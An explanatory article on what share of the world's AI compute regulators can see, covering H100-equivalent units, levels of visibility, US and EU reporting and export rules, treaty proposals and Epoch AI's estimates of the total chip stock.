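# What share of the world's AI compute can regulators see?

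## What does it mean for a regulator to see AI compute?

Compute, or computing power, is one of the main inputs to artificial intelligence, alongside data and algorithms. Developers use it to train a model, which means adjusting the model's internal numbers on large amounts of data, and running the finished model uses more. The largest systems need tens of thousands of specialized chips or more, running together on sites that can draw as much power as a city. Governments that want to know who is building such systems have therefore taken an interest in the chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains that data and algorithms are easy to copy and hard to trace, whereas chips are physical objects that somebody has to buy, house and power. Their output is also measurable, and very few companies can make them.

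A know-your-customer (KYC) rule requires companies that rent out compute to verify who their customers are, as banks must verify their account holders. A cluster-reporting rule requires the owner of a large group of chips to tell the government about it. Both rules can do little about chips outside their reach, so how well they work depends largely on what share of the world's AI compute a regulator can see, and on what "see" means.

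### Chips, stocks and owners

AI accelerators, or AI chips, are processors specialized for the parallel arithmetic that AI models require. Leading examples are Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, and a single chip draws about 1,000 watts at full load, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Epoch AI is a research group that tracks the inputs to AI progress, and most of the public numbers in this field are its estimates. The processors in laptops and phones do not count as AI chips. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) judge doubtful cases by whether the chip handles the number formats common in AI training, has units dedicated to multiplying matrices, has fast enough memory, and has been used to train a notable model.

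An old chip may do a small fraction of the work of a new one, so researchers usually convert chip counts into H100-equivalents (H100e), named after the Nvidia chip that was the most widely used in 2023 and 2024. The conversion divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, which is 1.979 × 10^15. Google's TPUv7 has a peak about 2.3 times as high, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e.

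The unit is based on chips' specification sheets, but real performance also depends on memory and on how fast chips exchange data. The two can differ widely. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute measured in the usual way grew 2.6-fold. In a regulator's visible share of compute, these errors cancel out if the chips it sees resemble those it doesn't, but not if the unseen chips are, say, Huawei chips whose rated speed overstates their real performance.

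The compute stock is the combined computing power of all the AI chips in existence at a given date, as opposed to the power added in a given year. The distinction matters more for AI chips than for power stations or ships because the stock is growing much faster. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that it roughly tripled in 2025, to about 20 million H100e. About two-thirds of the compute that existed at the end of 2025 had therefore been sold within the previous twelve months, and a perfect register drawn up in January and never updated would have covered only about a third of the stock by December.

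Some of the chips that have been sold are not yet running, because installation takes weeks or months. Epoch AI estimates that 16 million H100e were operational at the end of 2025 if the lag was one quarter, and 12 million if it was two. Uninstalled chips are still part of the stock, and a regulator may have more reason to care about them than about chips that have been running in a known building for years.

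A cluster is a group of AI chips at one site, linked by fast networking so that they can work on one task. In March 2025 the largest known example was Colossus, built in Memphis by Elon Musk's company xAI, which had 200,000 chips and needed about 300 megawatts of power. Pilz and colleagues require a cluster to be on a single contiguous campus, whereas Sastry and colleagues allow it to be spread over several places if it works as a single system. The difference matters for reporting thresholds, the size above which an owner must report a cluster. Depending on the definition, a developer with two linked campuses could have one cluster above the threshold or two below it.

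Most of these chips belong to hyperscalers, the largest data-center companies. The US hyperscalers are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Neoclouds are smaller, newer companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. The largest is CoreWeave. Epoch AI also lists Nebius, Nscale and Lambda, and there are at least dozens more. The chips' owners and users are often different companies. OpenAI and Anthropic, which make ChatGPT and Claude, rent nearly all their compute from others.

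### The assumption under test

Microsoft and some AI researchers had already suggested know-your-customer (KYC) checks for AI compute before Egan and Heim (2023) worked out a detailed scheme. Their paper, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that cloud companies check any customer whose total computation passed a threshold, initially about the amount used to train the leading models of the day. They argued that the burden would be light because the rule would affect few customers, at few American companies. They expected most customers to use far less than the threshold, a handful to use far more, and hardly any to fall in between.

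*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea by treating cloud companies as intermediaries for the regulator. One provider serves many AI firms, and far fewer companies can host advanced AI development than can run a bank. Cluster reporting followed a similar logic. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required reports from companies that "acquire, develop, or possess a potential large-scale computing cluster".

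Both kinds of rule assume that a few large operators, whom the government can identify, hold most of the compute that matters. The main evidence for this is Epoch AI's estimate that the five big American hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. By that measure, the assumption became safer over the period.

But concentrated ownership alone is not enough for the rules to work. Meta has no cloud division, so a duty to check customers would miss the compute it uses itself; Heim and colleagues included in-house use in their scheme for this reason. American companies may build abroad, where an American duty may not apply. A rule that relies on concentration could also reduce it. Egan and Heim warned that if the United States acted alone, customers who value privacy highly might move to providers in places with lighter rules, and compute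 might eventually shift away from the companies being watched. Concentration measured before such a rule takes effect may therefore not hold afterwards.

### Five levels of visibility

Sastry and colleagues point out that a regulator can learn only so much about how chips are used from knowing where they are and who owns them. It therefore helps to separate five levels of visibility.

Level 1, existence: the regulator knows that the chip exists, if only as part of a sales total.

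Level 2, owner: the regulator knows which company or institution holds it.

Level 3, site: the regulator knows which campus or building it is in.

Level 4, report: a law obliges someone to report the chip, or the cluster it belongs to, to that regulator.

Level 5, use: the regulator knows who is using the chip, and whether for training a model or for running one.

At the first three levels, the knowledge can come from any source, such as a company filing, a satellite picture or an outside researcher's estimate.

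Regulators can know that smuggled chips exist, but which companies now hold them is mostly guesswork. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e had entered China in breach of American export controls by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Nvidia sold these chips and booked the revenue, so a world total based on its sales includes them.

Compute can have a known owner but no known location. Google, for example, holds about 5 million H100e, roughly a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). But when Pilz and colleagues searched public sources for individual clusters, they found few of Google's TPUs, because the company publishes little about where it installs them. Their dataset captured only 10–20% of the world's capacity in clusters large enough for their study. Epoch AI has since located more compute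 using satellite images and building permits. By December 2026, its map of data centers covered an estimated 46% of deployed compute, with a range of 30% to 79%. Even at the top of that range, about a fifth of deployed compute is counted in sales figures but missing from the map.

Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia passes level 3 but fails level 4 for Washington and Brussels. Epoch AI located it and put its computing capacity at 7% of that of Colossus 2, xAI's newer site in the Memphis area, but Huawei doesn't have to report on it to either government. The Chinese authorities may know all about it, so level 4 only makes sense for a named regulator. The report must also be about compute. American data centers routinely apply for air-quality permits because their backup diesel generators pollute, and Epoch AI uses those documents to estimate a site's power. A county official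 who holds such a permit knows how many generators the site has but has no duty to ask about its chips.

Regulators can also have full reports on a cluster without knowing how it is used. The cluster clause of Executive Order 14110 covered a cluster's existence, location and total computing power. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, one of the world's largest clusters at about 300,000 H100e, to its competitor Anthropic. If the clause had still been in force, the deal could have gone ahead without changing any of the reported information.

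The levels do not always come in this order. For example, OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of data-center capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to about 1.7 million H100e, so the user is known even though many of the buildings are not. To keep the count consistent, a chip counts at a given level only if it also passes all the lower ones, so the visible amount never increases from one level to the next.

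### The visible share as a fraction

The visible share is the part of the compute stock that a given regulator can see at a given level. To calculate it, divide the world's owners into groups, so that each chip belongs to exactly one group, and write:

V(r, k) = [S₁ × f₁(r, k) + S₂ × f₂(r, k) + … + Sₙ × fₙ(r, k)] / S

S₁ is the stock held by the first group, in H100e, and f₁(r, k) is the share of that stock, from 0 to 1, that regulator r sees at level k. S is the total stock of all the groups. One group has to be "holders nobody has identified", or the denominator will leave out the chips that are hardest to see.

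Suppose the world has 100 units of compute and two countries, A and B, each with its own reporting law. Both regulators read the same public sources, so they know about the same owners and sites.

| Group | Stock | Owner known | Site known | Must report to A | Must report to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large cloud companies based in A | 60 | 60 | 36 | 30 | 6 |
| Smaller rental companies | 20 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
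| Companies based in B | 15 | 15 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Unidentified holders | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| World | 100 | 95 | 52 | 35 | 13 |

Regulator A could truthfully say it sees 95%, 52%, or 35% of the world's compute, depending on what it means by "see". By the definition that gives A 35%, regulator B sees 13%, even though the world's compute is the same for both and they read the same sources. If A's law requires reporting only the location and size of clusters, and A has no other way to learn who uses them, its share at the use level is zero.

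Compute held by unidentified holders also affects the share, because it counts in the denominator but never in the numerator. If these holders have 20 units instead of 5, the total rises to 115 and A's share falls from 35% to 30%, even though what A receives hasn't changed. Real estimates also have uncertain totals. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers only five chip designers, and the upper end of most of its 90% intervals is about twice the lower end.

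The share of compute a regulator sees also differs from the share of risk it sees. Sastry and colleagues think the amount of compute is a good rough guide to risk for general-purpose models at the frontier, but not for some narrow ones, and Egan and Heim concede that their scheme would miss less advanced models that already raise concerns about biological and chemical weapons. Much visible compute, meanwhile, carries little of the risk these rules address. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025, and much of what Google and Meta own goes into ranking posts, videos and advertisements. A regulator that saw only a third of all chips might therefore still see every frontier training run, if those runs all used chips in that third. Seeing the training runs helps less once a model is released. Epoch AI's *Data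 Insights* put the best open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, only six to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking skills in October 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, frontier performance reaches consumer hardware, such as a gaming PC, within about a year, and cluster thresholds don't cover such hardware.

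## Which compute do laws require anyone to report?

The reporting thresholds that researchers quote most often come from a few American legal texts, and the best known of them no longer apply. As of December 2026, none of the federal rules described below requires the owner of a large cluster in the United States to report its existence to the federal government. The American rules in force cover chip exports and certain foreign customers. The European Union requires reports on large training runs and on the electricity that data centers use, but neither report has to include the number of chips.

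### The American plan for a cluster register

Executive Order 14110 set the first threshold, requiring owners to report a cluster if its machines were in a single data center, had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform more than 10^20 operations per second together. Separately, anyone training a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the government about the training, the security of the model's weights (its trained parameters), and safety tests. The threshold was 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

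Under the order, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, sent a mandatory survey in January 2024 to the companies it had identified as building such models or planning to. In September 2024 it proposed in the Federal Register (2024) to replace the one-off survey with regular reports. The survey gave the government an early picture of the industry, but most of today's compute was sold after January 2024.

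Under the proposal, a company would have emailed BIS every quarter if it had a training run above 10^26 operations or a cluster above 10^20 operations per second, or planned to have one within six months. BIS would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. A company that had filed once would have had to keep filing until it had confirmed for seven quarters in a row that it had nothing to report. The six months' notice was probably the most useful part of the design, because the stock of AI compute grows so fast and BIS would have heard about many clusters before the chips arrived.

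BIS also raised the networking speed in its definition of a cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, which would have excluded slower clusters. It dropped the requirement that the machines be in one data center, so two campuses joined by a fast enough link could have counted as one cluster. The reporting duty would have applied to American citizens, permanent residents, anyone located in the United States, and companies organized under American law, including their foreign branches. The text names foreign branches but not foreign subsidiaries, so an American company that held a cluster through a subsidiary incorporated in Ireland, for example, might have had an argument for not reporting it.

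BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies would exceed its reporting thresholds, all of them wealthy technology firms, and that the paperwork would total 5,000 hours a year. The lower bound of zero is a little strange because BIS had surveyed the industry earlier that year. The upper bound is consistent with the assumption that a few large operators hold most of the compute that matters.

Had the rule taken effect, it would have brought the largest American-owned clusters to level 4, a legal duty to report. It might also have reached part of level 5, the use of the chips. When xAI rents Colossus 1 to Anthropic, for example, xAI would have reported the cluster and Anthropic would have reported any training run above the reporting threshold, so BIS could have matched the two reports. But the draft covered hardware less than its title suggests. Its list of topics for the follow-up questions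 covers training activities, control of the weights, safety tests and other safety matters. The notice mentions the location and computing power of clusters only when describing what the executive order demanded. The list was a minimum, so BIS could have asked about them anyway, but the draft did not require it to.

The public would have learned little either way, because BIS relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand records from industry to judge whether it can support national defense. The law bars the government from publishing what it collects unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defense. The proposal would therefore have increased the share of compute visible to BIS without changing the share visible to outside researchers. BIS's instruction to collect the data came from the executive order rather than from Congress,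 so it ended when the order was revoked in January 2025.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, requires developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations to publish safety information and report serious incidents. It doesn't require them to disclose their hardware.

### From operations per second to chips

The order and the proposal both describe the threshold as 10^20 "integer or floating-point" operations per second, without saying how long the numbers are. This matters because AI chips can work with numbers of different lengths, and they get through short ones faster. The H100's eight-bit peak of 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second falls by half, to 0.9895 × 10^15, on sixteen-bit numbers. Dividing the threshold by each rate gives:

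10^20 ÷ (1.979 × 10^15) ≈ 50,500 H100s at eight-bit precision

10^20 ÷ (0.9895 × 10^15) ≈ 101,000 H100s at sixteen-bit precision

An owner of 70,000 H100s is above the threshold if performance is measured in eight-bit numbers and below it if performance is measured in sixteen-bit numbers. The proposal's phrase "theoretical maximum" favors the eight-bit reading, because the chip is fastest in that format. But the proposal also specifies "for AI training", so a company that trains in sixteen-bit numbers could argue that its real maximum is half as high.

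BIS did settle two other ambiguities. Its proposal excludes the gains from "sparsity", a method of skipping multiplications by zero that chipmakers often include in their advertised speeds. Sparsity doubles the H100's figure, so counting it would have halved the number of H100s needed to reach the threshold, to about 25,000. The proposal also counts a multiplication followed by an addition, the basic step in AI arithmetic, as two operations, as Nvidia does when stating its chips' speeds.

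A cluster large enough to meet the threshold is expensive and uses a lot of electricity. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000. At that price, a threshold cluster of H100s would cost roughly $1.6 billion on the eight-bit reading and $3.2 billion on the other. It would draw 50 or 100 megawatts, respectively, at about one kilowatt per chip, a rule of thumb that includes the rest of the server and its cooling. Fewer chips are needed as chips improve, and about 22,000 of Google's TPUv7 chips would be enough to reach the threshold.

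The training threshold reaches smaller operators than the cluster threshold does. A cluster running at 10^20 operations per second needs just under 12 days to perform 10^26 operations at full speed. Real training runs fall well short of full speed, and at a third of it the job would take about five weeks. At that same fraction of full speed, a company with only 10,000 H100s could perform as many operations in about six months using eight-bit numbers. The training run would have brought that company under the rule even though its cluster was too small to report.

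American export controls avoid the problem of precision by using a different unit, total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. The H100's TPP is 15,832 at both 8-bit (1,979 × 8) and 16-bit (989.5 × 16) precision. A 70,000-chip cluster therefore has the same TPP whatever precision its owner trains in.

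### Chips that leave the country, and customers who never receive one

The United States requires a license to export its most powerful AI chips to certain countries. Exporters must state in their applications what they are shipping, how much, to whom and for what purpose. For licensed shipments, the government can therefore learn the owner and often the site, which is level 4 on the day of delivery. Chips sold inside the United States or to most American allies don't need an export license.

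In its last week, the Biden administration tried to extend licensing to nearly the whole world. Its January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule sorted countries into tiers. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that most fell into the middle tier, where each faced a cap on chip imports. The cap could rise if providers met strict security standards and agreed to demanding reporting rules, or if the country reached an understanding with Washington. BIS's *Advanced Compute Resources* shows that the agency set each country's allocation in total processing performance (TPP) and planned a public dashboard for the allocations. Enforcing the caps would have required a running total of American-controlled compute in each capped country, which is closer to an international register than anything BIS has run since.

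That never happened. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026. In between, the Commerce Department withdrew a separate draft rule, which an official called preliminary, that would have required American approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). BIS did change how it judges license applications for advanced chips, in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), but this gives it no information about chips that don't need a license.

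In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a separate know-your-customer rule. It would have required American cloud companies, and foreign firms reselling their services, to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report any foreigner who used their machines to train a large model that could help with hacking. The rule would not have covered American customers or compute that companies kept for their own use. Where it applied, the government would have learned who was training a model but not necessarily in which building, which is part of level 5 without levels 3 or 4.

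In November 2026 the government turned to export controls to reach foreign customers. Chinese companies already needed a license to buy advanced American chips, even for delivery outside China, but they could rent the same chips in a third country. According to a BIS press release (2026), the new rule should stop companies from getting around the restrictions this way. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license for chips that the exporter knows will go into a data center supplying "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The rule applies wherever the data center is, and a data center that takes on such customers later also needs a license. Commercial recommendation systems, such as those that pick products in online shops, are exempt.

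The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the rule defines "significant" as more than 12,000,000 TPP, in one data center or across several linked to work as one. At 15,832 TPP each, that is about 760 H100s, less than a sixtieth of the old cluster threshold even on the eight-bit reading. The rule took effect on November 19, 2026. Data centers already serving such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license or face restrictions on future chip supplies. BIS is taking comments until January 19.

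For the data centers that apply, this is the most revealing of the American rules in force, because an application has to include some information about the supplier, the chips and the renter. But it covers only a small share of the world's compute, and it depends on companies knowing their customers and coming forward. BIS requires data centers, chip exporters and foreign foundries (factories that make chips to other companies' designs) to investigate who owns or controls their customers, which is effectively a know-your-customer duty. Companies may keep the findings to themselves unless they apply for a license or are investigated. Chinese companies also seem able to stay under the threshold by splitting their rentals between suppliers. A company that rented 500 H100s from each of ten unconnected data centers would have 5,000 in total, but no single supplier would cross the threshold. Morrison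 Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider whether BIS would count them together, and whether to keep the machines serving Chinese customers separate from the rest.

The same rule adds a license requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that chips will be passed on to forbidden buyers. Companies with American headquarters don't need the license if the exporter reports the transaction. These reports are the closest thing to a register of American-owned compute abroad, and they are required for transactions of any size. But they cover only these five countries and only transactions from November 2026 onward, so regulators can see chips that American companies installed there earlier only if another record shows them.

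BIS also collects information when chips are manufactured. The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets out checks that foundries must make on new customers, and improved reporting on those who pose a higher risk of passing chips on. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* describes quarterly reports on "authorized" chip designers, who have not yet won full approval. The November 2026 rule narrowed the ways in which designers from certain countries can show that their chips fall outside the controls. These reports are good evidence that a chip exists (level 1), but they cover the company that designed it, which is often not the company that ends up owning it.

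### Europe's two duties

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bases reporting on models rather than computing clusters. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. The duty has applied since August 2025 and covers developers anywhere in the world who put such a model on the European market. Unlike any cluster rule, it can therefore entitle the Commission to notice of a model trained in Texas or Beijing.

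The notice is about the amount of arithmetic, though, and the two articles don't require the developer to say which chips did it or where. Even 1,000 H100s running at a third of their eight-bit speed would cross the European threshold in about six months, so a notification doesn't imply that a large cluster exists. It gives regulators part of the information at level 5 and none from the levels below, and it adds no chips under the counting rule used for the visible share.

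The other duty comes from energy law. Under the EU's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive and a 2024 regulation that supplements it, data centers whose computing equipment needs 500 kilowatts or more, equivalent to about 500 H100s at a kilowatt per chip, must report every year to a European database. They report information such as power, energy use, water and general server capacity, and AI chips go into the same database as a bank's ordinary servers. The duty depends on where the data center is, whoever owns it, so an American cloud company has to report its site in Frankfurt but not its site in Virginia.

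European officials therefore have something close to level 3 for sizable data centers on their own territory, but they don't know which ones hold AI chips. Matching the two datasets would be of limited help, because a model reported to Brussels may have been trained on another continent. Adding a question about AI accelerators to the energy form would probably increase the visible share more than lowering the AI Act's threshold would, and it would use an existing reporting system.

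### Thresholds in treaty proposals

Researchers who want an international agreement to limit AI development have proposed far lower thresholds than any government has. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would put every group of more than 16 H100-equivalents into monitored facilities, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access. Training runs above 10^22 operations would need approval, and the agreement would ban those above 10^24. They made the ban strict on purpose, noting that nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous and that strong recent models needed only a few times more than 10^24 operations (about 4 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B).

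The figure of 16 chips fits the ban well but the approval threshold less well. Running at full eight-bit speed, 16 H100s would need almost exactly a year to reach the ban's 10^24 operations, but would pass the approval threshold of 10^22 in under four days. Somebody with 16 unmonitored chips could therefore skip the approval step for a small run without much risk.

Comparisons of these proposals can mislead, because some thresholds mark where a license becomes necessary and others where the activity becomes illegal. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) separates the two. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposed requiring a license for clusters starting at 10^18 operations per second and banning them starting at 10^20. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, proposes 10^17 for licensing and 10^19 for the ban.

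| Threshold | As written | H100s at eight-bit | H100s at sixteen-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues: monitoring | More than 16 H100e | 16 | 16 |
| Miotti and colleagues: license | 10^17 per second | 51 | 101 |
| Aguirre: license | 10^18 per second | 505 | 1,010 |
| US remote-access rule: license | 12,000,000 TPP | 760 | 760 |
| Miotti and colleagues: ban | 10^19 per second | 5,050 | 10,100 |
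| US cluster proposal of 2024: report | 10^20 per second | 50,500 | 101,000 |
| Aguirre: ban | 10^20 per second | 50,500 | 101,000 |

Aguirre would thus ban clusters at the size where the Biden administration wanted reporting to begin. Koopmanschap and Barten find that facilities whose owners don't try to hide them are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents and much harder to find below that. If the owners do try to hide them, even sites of 10,000 to 100,000 might escape notice. Every threshold in the upper half of the table, including the one now in American law, is below 10,000, so a regulator can't rely on satellites to enforce it and depends on sales records, licenses and informants.

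People who draft treaty proposals seem to know this, since most of their proposals rely on records. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include a register of where chips are and five include reports on how they are used, while only two include know-your-customer checks at cloud companies. The agreement that Scher and colleagues describe would bring almost all AI chips to level 5, but it would require letting foreign inspectors into commercial data centers. They concede that the political will for it doesn't yet exist.

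### Rules and drafts as of December 2026

| Rule | Threshold | Who reports | Level reached | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, cluster clause | 10^20 operations per second in one data center | Cluster owners | 4 | Revoked January 2025 |
| US cluster-reporting proposal | 10^20 per second, or a training run above 10^26 operations | US persons and companies | 4, part of 5 | Proposed September 2024; the order behind it is revoked |
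| US cloud customer proposal | Foreign customers; large training runs by foreigners | US cloud companies and their foreign resellers | Part of 5 | Proposed January 2024 |
| AI Diffusion Rule | National caps in TPP | Exporters and data-center operators | 4 for exported chips | Never enforced; rescinded November 2026 |
| US draft on worldwide chip permits | AI chip exports to any country | Exporters | 4 for exported chips | Withdrawn March 2026 |
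| US export licenses | Advanced chips going to listed countries | Exporters | 4 at delivery | In force; five countries added November 2026 |
| US remote-access rule | 12,000,000 TPP supplied to companies from China and other listed places | Exporters and data centers applying for licenses | 5, for those customers only | In force since November 19, 2026; open for comment |
| US foundry rule | Advanced chips made for newer or unapproved designers | Foundries | 1 | In force since 2025; tightened November 2026 |
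| EU AI Act, Articles 51 and 52 | Training run above 10^25 operations | Model developers | None for chips | Applies since August 2025 |
| EU data-center energy reporting | 500 kilowatts of computing equipment | Data-center operators | 3, without identifying AI chips | In force; yearly reports |
| Treaty proposals | From 16 H100e to 10^18 per second for monitoring or licensing | Chip owners and governments | Up to 5 | Proposals only |

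## How much AI compute exists?

To work out what share of the world's AI compute a regulator can see, we need to know the total stock. Nobody keeps a register of all the chips, so researchers estimate the total from chipmakers' accounts. They divide a company's revenue from AI chips by the average price to get the number sold, then multiply by each chip's speed relative to an H100. Adding up several years of sales gives the stock.

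### From revenue to chips

Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI, and Nvidia also publishes the most useful accounts. Every quarter it reports revenue from data-center compute separately from revenue from networking, the cables and switches that connect chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* starts with the compute revenue, which was $111 billion from February to October 2025. It assumes that 95–99% of this came from hardware and the rest from software and cloud services, then divides the money among chip models. Nvidia rarely publishes that split, but its executives give investors hints, such as that Blackwell chips brought in "nearly 70%" of compute revenue in early 2025.

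Prices are less certain. Most Blackwell chips come in racks of 72, and analysts estimate that a rack of the B200 version costs $2.6 million to $3.5 million, or $36,000 to $49,000 per chip. Part of that price covers networking equipment, which Nvidia books as separate revenue, and other companies assemble some of the racks and supply some of the parts. Epoch AI therefore assumes $33,000 to $42,000 for a B200, and $38,000 to $49,000 for the B300, a later version with more memory.

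The B300 in the third quarter of 2025 makes a good worked example. Epoch AI's figures imply that it earned Nvidia about $23.27 billion in those three months, and they use a typical price of $43,000:

$23.27 billion ÷ $43,000 ≈ 541,000 chips

541,000 chips × 2.53 H100e per chip ≈ 1.37 million H100e

The same revenue would mean 612,000 chips at $38,000 each, or 475,000 at $49,000 each. Epoch AI's 90% interval runs from 461,000 to 638,000 chips, so most of its width comes from uncertainty about the price, and the rest from uncertainty about the revenue.

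Epoch AI gets its intervals by Monte Carlo sampling. A computer draws a price, a revenue split and the other uncertain inputs at random from their ranges, calculates the number of chips, and repeats this many times. The median result becomes the estimate, and the middle 90% of results become the interval. The interval is only as reliable as the ranges, which the researchers choose partly by judgment. Epoch AI calls its widening of the B200 price range "somewhat unprincipled".

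Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 6 million Blackwell chips outside China. Huang counted each Blackwell chip as two because it contains two processor dies, so his figure equals 3 million Blackwells by the usual count. For comparison, Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells.

The Hopper match is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI used Huang's figures to set its price assumptions. According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI found a bug that had made Nvidia's 2024–2025 prices higher than intended. Fixing it pushed the estimate of H100s and H200s above Huang's figure, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions and ended up almost where it had started. The Blackwell figure is a better test, and the model's estimate was about 15% too low. If Huang's round numbers are exact, the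 model is about 0.9 million H100e too low overall, because each missing Blackwell counts for two and a half times as much as each extra Hopper.

### Chipmakers that publish less

Google doesn't say how many TPUs it has. It buys them through Broadcom, which turns Google's designs into finished chips and reported about $20 billion in AI chip revenue in 2025. Roughly 65% of that came from custom processors, and Google was by far the largest customer, so Epoch AI estimates that Google spent around $12 billion. Epoch estimates the price of each chip by adding up the costs of the processor, memory, packaging and other parts, then adding Broadcom's profit margin. By this method, a TPUv7 costs $4,600 to $5,500 to make and sells for about $12,000. One research firm put the price at $8,000, which would mean 50% more chips for the same money.

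The mix of chip models matters even more. In January 2026 Epoch AI revised its assumptions about how quickly Google switches production to newer TPUs. The revision raised its estimate of the number of TPUs by only 5%, but raised its estimate of their combined compute by 36%.

Amazon's case shows how far off an estimate based on data center sites can be. Epoch AI first estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million units of Trainium2, its main AI chip. That figure relied on satellite images and company statements about two large sites that Amazon built for Anthropic, and on guesses about the share of all Trainium2 chips held there. In a note to its January table, Epoch AI said it was relatively confident that shipments had exceeded 2 million. In February Amazon announced that 1.4 million had "landed", and Epoch AI cut its estimate to match. The sites had given a sound lower limit of about 1 million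 chips, but the guesses about chips elsewhere were too high. The correction removed about 0.7 million H100e, or roughly 4% of the world total.

Estimates of 2025 output at Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, differ by a factor of four. The US Commerce Department put it at 200,000 chips, while the research firm SemiAnalysis projected about 805,000. Epoch AI sides mostly with SemiAnalysis because its work is more detailed, and suspects that the official figure counts only chips made entirely within China. Epoch AI estimates about 800,000 chips, or 530,000 H100e. The disagreement matters for estimates of China's compute but changes the world total by only about 2%. Epoch AI's dataset also includes Cambricon, a smaller Chinese company that publishes its unit sales. Its AI chips added only about 29,000 H100e in 2025.

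### The total, year by year

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative AI compute at more than 15 million H100 equivalents. Epoch AI later estimated that the total was about 20 million at the end of 2025.

Most of the difference comes from sales that the January figure left out because Nvidia's accounts then ran only to October 2025. The quarterly estimates in the January 28 table, which still lacked much of the fourth quarter, add up to 18.1 million H100e. Epoch AI's later figures for spending on Nvidia chips imply about 2.2 million more from that quarter, and the Trainium correction subtracts 0.7 million. The total is then 19.6 million, not counting the rest of Google's and AMD's sales that quarter.

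Nvidia's prices are the largest potential source of error in the total, because a mistake in them would affect most of it. If the prices Epoch AI uses were 15% too high throughout, the world would have about 2 million more H100e than Epoch AI estimates.

### Seven months or nine

In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that AI compute had been growing 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1, which means that it doubled every seven months. In October Epoch AI published a slower rate of 2.5-fold a year, or a doubling every nine months. The conversion between the two forms, for a yearly growth factor g, is:

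doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln g

Both rates measure growth in quarterly sales, so they differ mainly because they cover different periods. The January trend line starts in 2022 and includes 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and sales grew roughly sixfold. The October rate starts in 2024.

A gap in the data also made the January line steeper. Epoch AI has figures for AMD, Amazon and Huawei only from 2024 onward. It considers the effect minimal because these companies had sold less than 10% of all compute by then. But the line is based on quarterly sales, and the three companies supplied about a quarter of the compute sold in the first quarter of 2024. Some of the apparent growth therefore comes from adding these companies to the dataset, though probably not enough to put the true rate outside the published interval.

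In an older estimate covering only Nvidia chips, Epoch AI found that compute had grown 2.3-fold a year since 2019. The recent rate therefore looks like a return to near that pace after an exceptional year. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

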